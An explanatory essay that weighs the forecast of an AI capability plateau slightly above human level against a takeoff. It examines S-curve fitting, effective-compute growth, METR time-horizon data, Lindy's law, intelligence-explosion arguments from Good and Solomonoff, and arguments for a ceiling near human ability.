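# An AI plateau just above human ability, and what would prevent a hardware takeoff

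## What the question asks

The mildly superhuman plateau is the forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will keep improving until it is somewhat better than the best human experts at most mental work, and that progress will then level off. People who hold this view usually draw the future as an S-shaped curve. The rival forecast is a takeoff, in which AI helps to build better AI, progress is rapid and accelerating, and AI soon far exceeds human ability. The difference matters for policy because governments would have time to adapt to a plateau but might have very little during a takeoff. A plateau might also be temporary. If chips kept getting better and more numerous after progress stalled, they could restart it, which raises the question of whether an international agreement could prevent that.

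### The S-shaped curve

A sigmoid, or S-curve, rises almost exponentially at first, slows after an inflection point and then flattens out towards a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. The growth rate, as a share of the current level y, is k(1 − y/L). While y is tiny compared with L, the rate is almost exactly k and the curve looks like exponential growth. At half the ceiling, the rate is half of k. This is the inflection point, after which the curve gets less steep. At 90% of the ceiling, the rate is a tenth of k.

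Epidemics have roughly this shape. Cases multiply while most people can still catch the disease, then tail off as fewer people are left to infect. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) also gives a messier example, the air speed record. Engines went through three or four generations, each of which improved for a while and then hit a limit, so the record was several S-curves stacked on top of one another. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Alexander says the last type of engine had reached its limit by then, and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop a successor.

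That ending conflates a ceiling with a slowdown. A ceiling is a level that no amount of further effort gets past. In a slowdown, progress drags because inputs grow more slowly or each gain takes more resources, and it can pick up again when money or new ideas arrive. The two look the same on a graph for a long time. Alexander accepts the slogan that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but complains that it gives no date. Inferring a ceiling from the recent record of how long a task AI systems can finish has the same problem.

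### How far above human is "mildly superhuman"?

The most useful definitions for this purpose come from a group at Google DeepMind. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their bar for superintelligence is far higher. A superintelligence outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every field. To give a feel for the size of the gap, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years on a single problem, with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, and do it perhaps ten times faster. (The year 2010 is there so that the humans cannot cheat by building a superintelligence first.)

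Genewein and colleagues do not subdivide the range between one median person and an entire research field, though they remark that a system at expert level across the board, and no higher, would fall within it. The imagined plateau is also in this range, a little above expert level. "Mildly superhuman" here means better than the best individual experts at most mental work, but not better than large, well-organised groups of them. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. In those terms, the forecast is that AI+ arrives, but AI++ comes much later or never.

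Anyone who owns one mildly superhuman system can run many copies of it, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. So for the forecast to come true, there must be a limit on what one system can do, and many copies working together must also fall short of a large human organisation. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted.

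The plateau would start from models more capable than the chatbots of 2024. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. Genewein and colleagues list other feats from 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system, with draft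 patches. They still do not call current models AGI because the models' abilities, though superhuman in many respects, are not yet general enough.

Forecasts of a plateau quickly become outdated in these conditions. In March 2025, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* to keep very wide error bars. He would not have been surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they stopped improving after a year or two and only got cheaper. He also listed some limits that a sceptic might expect language models never to pass, and noted that they had already partly passed most of them. The last limit he could think of was that models cannot generate new knowledge. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new knowledge by any reasonable standard, so a sceptic now needs to propose a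 different limit. The proof is also some evidence against a plateau below the level of large expert groups, since mathematicians had been working on the problem since 1859. However, they were never one coordinated team, and Alpöge worked alongside the model.

### What drives progress: effective compute

Compute is the computing power used to train, run or experiment with AI. People often count it in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. More compute has reliably produced better models, and so have better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute combines the two in one measure, so making a company's algorithms three times as efficient raises it about as much as tripling the company's stock of chips.

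Genewein and colleagues build their estimate of its growth from three factors. Better chips raise the amount of compute a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year. Spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, so that a result that took 900 units of compute this year takes 300 next year and 100 the year after. The factors multiply:

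1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to a factor of ten a year, which compounds to a factor of 1,000 in three years and 10 billion in a decade.

All three numbers are uncertain. The figure for chips is probably the most reliable because it draws on six decades of data. The figure for spending draws on only about one decade and assumes that investors will keep supporting such growth. The threefold figure for algorithms comes from work on how much compute it takes to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, while a more recent estimate across many benchmarks is about sixfold. Using six instead of three raises the product to 22.5, while keeping three but holding spending flat lowers it to 4.5. Because the factors multiply, an error in any one of them changes the product by the same proportion, and the error compounds with every year of extrapolation.

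Effective compute is also only an input, and it is harder to settle how much ability it produces. If every equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before, then tenfold growth each year produces linear progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. AI ability can therefore flatten because the inputs stop growing, or because they keep growing but add less and less ability.

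AI could keep getting cheaper to run even if its ability stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, even if spending does not grow. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A world on the plateau could therefore have far more AI than the world of 2026, even if none of it were much cleverer.

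### The opposing idea, from Good to takeoff

The statistician I. J. Good considered both forecasts when computers could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected people to build a machine as intelligent as a gifted person, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might instead have a "ceiling". In that case, machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the work would look uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. Today's version of the ceiling is a little above the best human minds rather than below them, as Good's was.

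Three years later, Good gave the argument its classic form in an article on the first "ultraintelligent machine", meaning a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine can design better machines than humans can. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion".

Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, put a version of this into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers.

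dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines to join it. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that the human community alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Under these assumptions, c reaches infinity on a definite date. If R = 1, meaning a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, that date is 4.6 years away. If R = 0.01, it is about 21.5 years away, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

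Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. Still, with R at 0.1, he thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within about 11 years.

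Chalmers identified a weak point in Good's argument, which is the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered a case in which this fails, and a 10% improvement leads to only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if AI kept improving itself forever, these gains would compound to only about 21%.

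The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it. Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff likely because he expected the effort to rise during a takeoff and the resistance to fall. *Superintelligence 6* finds this argument unpersuasive. Today the debate is mostly about AI that could do all the research work of an AI company. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes researchers who expect such systems to set off a feedback loop, and sceptics who expect physical bottlenecks to hold it back.

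People who expect a takeoff can accept that growth follows an S-curve. Genewein and colleagues take the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth seriously, but they note that in finite natural systems friction slows growth long before anything becomes infinite. They say it is unknown when friction would take over in AI research done by AI. Much of the disagreement is about how high the curve rises before growth slows.

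### Four claims

The plateau forecast sounds like one prediction but contains four:

1. Progress in AI slows down.
2. It slows just above human ability, and not well below or far above it.
3. AI research done by AI systems does not carry progress further.
4. More and better hardware does not restart progress, or somebody stops it from doing so.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. Progress might slow as predicted, but only after AI has passed the level of large expert organisations. Human researchers might run out of ideas when AI reaches the predicted level, but AI researchers might then find more. Or the forecast might hold for ten years, until chips become cheap enough for companies to afford training runs that nobody could try before. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the ones above it on the list are true, the whole forecast has about a 41% chance.

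Separating the claims also makes it harder to argue for one and assume the rest. Chalmers similarly asked anyone who doubts an intelligence explosion to state where they think the argument fails. His list of possible obstacles includes an upper limit on intelligence close to the human level, diminishing returns, shortages of resources, a lack of desire to build such systems, and active prevention. He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the technology itself. He considered motivational obstacles, in which people or machines choose not to go on, the most likely to matter.

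The plateau forecast's claim about hardware can come true in two ways, only one of which depends on human choice. Extra chips may add little, either because the ceiling is real or because each gain in ability has become too expensive. The plateau is then natural, and no one has to maintain it. Alternatively, extra chips would restart progress, but governments prevent companies from making or using them. The plateau then results from policy and lasts only while governments can enforce it.

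## What an S-shaped curve can and cannot show

The claim that AI progress will slow often rests on a curve fitted to past data. Every logistic curve has a ceiling, but its early part contains almost no information about how high the ceiling is. Problems with the best-known attempt to find the inflection point in AI progress emerged within two weeks, and the exponential forecasts it criticised have also been wrong, mostly by being too low.

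### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

For a logistic curve that starts at 1 and doubles each period while it is far below its ceiling L, the formula becomes:

y(t) = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t))

Suppose one such curve has a ceiling of 100 and another has a ceiling of 10,000. After three periods they have reached:

100 / (1 + 99/8) ≈ 7.5

10,000 / (1 + 9,999/8) ≈ 8.0

They differ by about 6%, although one ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other. After ten periods the difference is tenfold.

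| Periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 99.7 | 7,662 | 32,768 |

A forecaster who had only the first three periods would need measurements accurate to a few per cent to tell these curves apart, and measurements of AI ability are much less accurate than that. Waiting for the inflection point is of limited help, because a logistic curve is then at half its ceiling, which is also about half of what an unlimited exponential would have reached. If measurements can be off by a factor of two, the inflection point can pass before anyone can be sure of it.

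The height of the ceiling has little effect on the timing. The lower curve reaches its inflection point after 6.6 periods and the higher one after 13.3. If ability doubles every four months, raising the ceiling a hundredfold delays the inflection point by a little over two years.

### METR's time horizon

Most of the argument about the shape of AI progress uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

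To estimate it, METR hires skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how sharply success falls off, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes how one model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, so it is not evidence about whether progress over the years is S-shaped.

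A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually works for less time, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary between tasks of the same length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with results that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

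In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used a larger set of 228 tasks and found faster recent growth. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole record, 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. A single logistic curve cannot produce that pattern, because its proportional growth rate only falls. METR says it does not fit one because growth in the horizon has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that when the data cover only the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings, as in the example above.

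Some of the speed-up may come from how time horizons are measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's estimates are about 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and an hour for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Models therefore crossed the flat stretch between those dates, which probably made progress look faster than it was. The flat stretch cannot explain the growth since then, because beyond 30 minutes each tenfold increase in human time adds about the same amount of difficulty.

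### The case for an inflection point in 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The fitted curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. METR had claimed that a sigmoid fit would put the inflection point far in the future.

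A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling on its inflection date. METR's estimates for models on either side of this fit's inflection date were 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025), so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the shape. They split ability into two parts. "Base" ability comes from the size of a model, its data and its ordinary training. "Reasoning" ability comes from training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. For a model released on date d:

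horizon = γ₁ × base(d) × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning(d))

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes, and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason in this way. When both parts are sigmoids, the inflection points fall on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was already levelling off because further scaling had become too expensive, but the rise of reasoning hid the slowdown. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens while METR's curve keeps climbing.

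They compared five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the horizon that a curve predicts and METR's estimate:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoid | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible splines | 511.80 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 |

The single sigmoid typically misses the horizons by about 5 minutes, and METR's exponential by about 18. It is unsurprising that the single sigmoid came first, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise exactly this error. METR had chosen its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the three base-and-reasoning curves were fitted to predict success on individual tasks.

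Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison unfair. They also admit that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated the assumption that base and reasoning ability multiply. Those two components are a crude summary of everything that goes into a model. Ge and colleagues describe continued exponential growth as plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are rather than to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The conference version has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but keeps that disclaimer.

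### Minutes or logarithms

Whether errors are measured in minutes or in logarithms largely determines which models the curve has to fit closely. If a curve misses a recent model's 170-minute horizon by 10%, the error is 17 minutes, which squares to 289. If it predicts 8 minutes for an old model whose horizon is 4, it is wrong by a factor of two, but the squared error is only 16. In minutes, then, the 10% miss counts 18 times as much as the twofold miss. In logarithms, the twofold miss counts about 50 times as much.

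A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the newest models. Only five of the 15 models came out in 2025, and METR's original estimates for them were 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. These estimates lie close to a straight line when plotted against release date. A sigmoid is straightest around its inflection point, so the best-fitting sigmoid tends to have that point somewhere in the middle of a straight run of data. This run lasted from February to November 2025, and the fit put the inflection point in June.

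Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement error grows with the horizon. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The original estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes, with an interval from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. An error of five minutes would be negligible for Claude Opus 4.5 but huge for GPT-4. However, logarithms also compress the top of the scale, so a recent slowdown looks like a small dip below a long straight line and is easy to dismiss as noise.

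### What happened next

METR had added Opus 4.5 to its public chart in December 2025, too late for the set of 15 models. Its horizon was already above the single sigmoid's implied ceiling of 200 minutes, although the confidence interval included 200 minutes. METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even 5.3 hours, or about 320 minutes, is far above the ceiling. METR used its newer task suite for this estimate. Switching to that suite had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but a change of that size would not account for the gap.

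In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the Pennsylvania paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids, ahead of forecasters who kept expecting the growth of solar power or the fall in birth rates to level off. The list is one-sided because Scott Alexander included only cases in which people predicted a leveling-off too early. It would also be easy to list exponentials that people extrapolated for too long.

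The long-run exponential also underestimated 2026, though by much less than the single sigmoid. Extending the seven-month doubling trend since 2019 gave a leading horizon of slightly less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of anything below about 15. By May, METR's estimate was already at least 16.

By then, METR's tasks had become too easy to give reliable measurements. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends heavily on a few results. METR now labels every measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so a model that had stalled at 20 hours would be hard to tell from one that had reached 50. The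 shortage of hard tasks could hide a real plateau for a while, or make progress seem to have stopped when it hadn't.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (November 2026), reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR's harder tasks may have gone to more skilled people. The human times would then be too short by a margin that grew with task difficulty, and the slope would be wrong too.

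On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's exponential trend has therefore continued past the date in July when the two forecasts were supposed to diverge. However, most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates.

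Progress is harder to measure on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The best recent models are "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links the gap between checkable tasks and judgment tasks to training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore continue while progress on judgment stalls, but there are too few judgment tasks to show a trend either way.

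Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger criticism. He calculates horizons at an 80% success rate from data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. Faisal reports these horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart to the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations did. If he is right, METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in ordinary research work, and perhaps how fast it is improving there. But four months of slower growth is not enough to show that progress is reaching a ceiling.

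### The Remote Labor Index

Another measure of messy work has risen quickly. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is improving only on tidy tasks with automatic scoring.

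The index will nevertheless follow an S-curve whatever happens to AI, because no score can exceed 100%. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% increased the odds of success about 27-fold in 13 months. If the odds kept growing at the same monthly rate, as they do on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the score would pass 50% within two months and 90% in about ten, and then flatten. A perfect score would mean only that AI had matched the professionals on every project, so the index would level off at human level even if AI kept improving far beyond it. Many other benchmarks that score AI against human work have the same ceiling.

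Models that score high on such tests can also do disappointingly elsewhere. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Even if we can't tell from a curve where it will level off, we might still be able to estimate how long the trend will continue. In May 2026, Alexander suggested that people who do not trust any detailed model of AI progress default to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because you would have to have arrived at the end of a very long cycle.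 If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The mathematics is short. Say a trend has lasted a years so far and will last T years in total. If we are looking at it from a random moment in its life, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts beyond a total of t years only if a/T is less than a/t, so:

P(T > t) = a/t

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes a equal to 7. The chance that the trend reaches nine years is 7/9, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%. The chance that it reaches 14 years is one half, so the median forecast is another seven years. (The mean is infinite under this formula, so "on average" has to refer to the median.)

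The answer depends heavily on the start date. If the trend began with AlexNet in 2012, the chance that it ends within two years is about 12%. If the relevant trend is the one driven by reasoning models, which began in September 2024, the chance is about 55%. Alexander's wording causes a problem, because he says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's doubling time shortened markedly around the start of 2024. Counting from then gives a chance of about 46% that the trend changes shape again within two years, though that change could be a further acceleration.

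The formula is also only one of a family called Pareto distributions, which have the general form P(T > t) = (a/t)^α. Alexander's figure uses α = 1. With α = 2, the chance of an end within two years rises to 40%, and with α = 0.5 it falls to 12%. Alexander wonders what it would mean for AI progress to follow such a distribution.

A deeper problem with Lindy's law is that nobody is observing AI at a random moment. People ask when the boom will end partly because it has become so expensive, and that expense is a reason to expect growth in money, power or chips to slow at some point. Alexander agrees that forecasters who know about those limits should use them, and he offers the law only to people who treat AI progress as a black box. The law is more useful as a check on unsupported pessimism. Someone who is confident of a plateau by 2028 needs a better reason than that all exponentials eventually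 bend.

Even a correct forecast of when the trend will end would leave open how high it will reach. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, two more years would multiply the time horizon by about a hundred, from a working week to around 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time human work. Even in Alexander's unlucky 22% of cases, a trend that ended on schedule could still finish far above today's level.

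### One S-curve after another

Progress can continue after one S-curve levels off, as Alexander's example of the air speed record shows. A forecaster who fitted a sigmoid to the speeds of propeller aircraft might have correctly predicted the limit for propellers but badly underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly.

The model that Ge and colleagues use is a version of this in which the components multiply. When components multiply, their growth rates add:

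total growth rate = k₁(1 − y₁/L₁) + k₂(1 − y₂/L₂) + …

A component contributes its full k to the growth rate while it is far below its ceiling, then less and less until it reaches the ceiling and contributes nothing. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem for a simplified case, in which equally steep sigmoids have evenly spaced inflection points. Growth is exponential before the first of these points, slows as each component nears its ceiling, and stops soon after the last point. All the components are growing from the start here, so the total growth rate can only fall. In their full model, growth can also speed up, because the factor (1 + γ₂ × reasoning) is close to 1 while reasoning ability is tiny but can then rise quickly. This is a reasonable explanation of why METR's doubling time got shorter after 2023.

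By the same arithmetic, an exponential continues only if another component starts growing about as fast whenever one levels off. In aviation this happened several times and then stopped, because nobody had enough reason to develop another type of engine. A new curve needs both an idea that works and someone willing to fund it, and earlier successes guarantee neither. Ge and colleagues make the same point about METR's forecast, which they read as a bet that breakthroughs will keep arriving. Breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but their model contains only one shift in the source of growth, from base ability to reasoning, which is weak evidence that they will keep coming regularly.

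AI can help with AI research, whereas faster aircraft did little to help engineers invent the next engine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI already helps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the central estimate as a doubling of the pace of progress since October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase probably due to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. If it is roughly right, the search for the next S-curve has more researchers than the search for a faster aircraft engine ever had, though it may still fail.

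## Whether a ceiling would lie near human ability

If the record of past progress cannot show where AI will level off, the plateau forecast needs another reason to expect a ceiling just above human ability. AI might level off there because it learns by copying people, depends on human concepts, and needs people to grade its work, or because many tasks leave little room to improve on the best human performance. The main reason to doubt such a ceiling is that machines do not share the human brain's biological limits.

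### Copying is easier than discovering

A 12-year-old can learn calculus, although it took some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century to invent it. The copying argument applies the same idea to machines:

1. AI systems get most of their skills from records of human work.
2. Copying a skill is much easier than discovering a new one.
3. At the frontier of human knowledge, there is nobody left to copy.

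Progress should therefore slow sharply when AI reaches that frontier.

This would explain why the plateau lies a little above the best individuals. Each person knows only a small fraction of what people know collectively, so a system that had copied all of it would outdo everyone. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, puts AI's probable upper limit at a very intelligent person who has all human knowledge in their head. The essay adds that intelligence achieves little without the right information. In its example, someone with an IQ of 150 who grows up in the rainforest will be very good at identifying plants but won't suddenly discover quantum physics.

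The argument supports a slowdown rather than a ceiling. People discover things, and the premises don't rule out AI doing so at a similar pace or faster.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess, shogi and Go, surpassed human level without training on human games. Its neural network takes a position, proposes promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then explores where those moves lead and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero plays against itself using this search, and trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

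Developers now do something similar with language models. A model works on a problem for longer or tries it many times, a program picks out the good answers, and developers train the next model on them. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have started to match and overtake the initial training in compute use. The premise that AI gets most of its skills from human records is becoming less true.

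Board games suit self-play unusually well, though, because the rules of chess are a perfect simulation of chess. AlphaZero could practise as much as needed under exactly the conditions it would face in a real game. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* objects that a simulation of anything messier is only as good as the assumptions built into it. A self-driving car that learns in a simulator may be unprepared for situations its programmers never thought of. Self-play therefore answers the copying argument well where someone can build an accurate simulator or an automatic test, but less well elsewhere.

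Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that even a model trained to imitate people might surpass them. To predict text well, a model has to learn a lot about the people who wrote it, and it might then work out what someone wiser than any of them would say. This is plausible if the imagined person is only modestly wiser, but someone would still have to check whether the answer was wise or only sounded wise.

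### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a deeper version of the worry, which they call the abstraction barrier and credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. It builds on Lerchner's paper about consciousness, *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). Lerchner argues that computation is a description of a physical process and not part of the process itself. For instance, the voltage in a chip varies continuously, and it represents ones and zeros only because somebody has decided which voltages count as ones and which as zeros. On this view, only a being with experiences can sort continuous physical states into meaningful symbols.

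The argument for a ceiling near human ability is that fundamentally new concepts come from experiencing the world and sorting it into symbols. On this view, AI systems experience nothing and work with symbols that people have already made, so they can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. A single system would stay at about the human level, apart from being faster and having a better memory.

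The argument is weakest where it moves from consciousness to discovery. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends Lerchner, stresses that he is mainly arguing against the idea that AI systems can be conscious. It argues that if two different machines can run the same computation, the computation must be something abstract that they share, and somebody has to decide which machines count as running it. Even if that is correct, an unconscious machine might find useful concepts. If a system sorted telescope images into groups that no astronomer had thought of, and its predictions improved as a result, it would have done what science needs from a new concept, whether or not it experienced anything.

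Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual quantity of text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. That seems right, but nobody alive in 1650 could have done it either. Getting from the physics of 1650 to Einstein took generations of scientists and many new instruments. A failure would show that one model cannot replace more than two centuries of physics, which is a much weaker claim than that it cannot form a new concept.

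Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In 2025 he said that AI clearly could not do this and that something was still missing. But Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years and proposes this test as a way to recognise it.

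Models trained only on historical text are still too small for this kind of test to be very informative. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1930. Genewein and colleagues mention modern collections of three trillion tokens, more than ten times as many. Telling a leading model to pretend that the year is 1911 does not work either, because this does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events.

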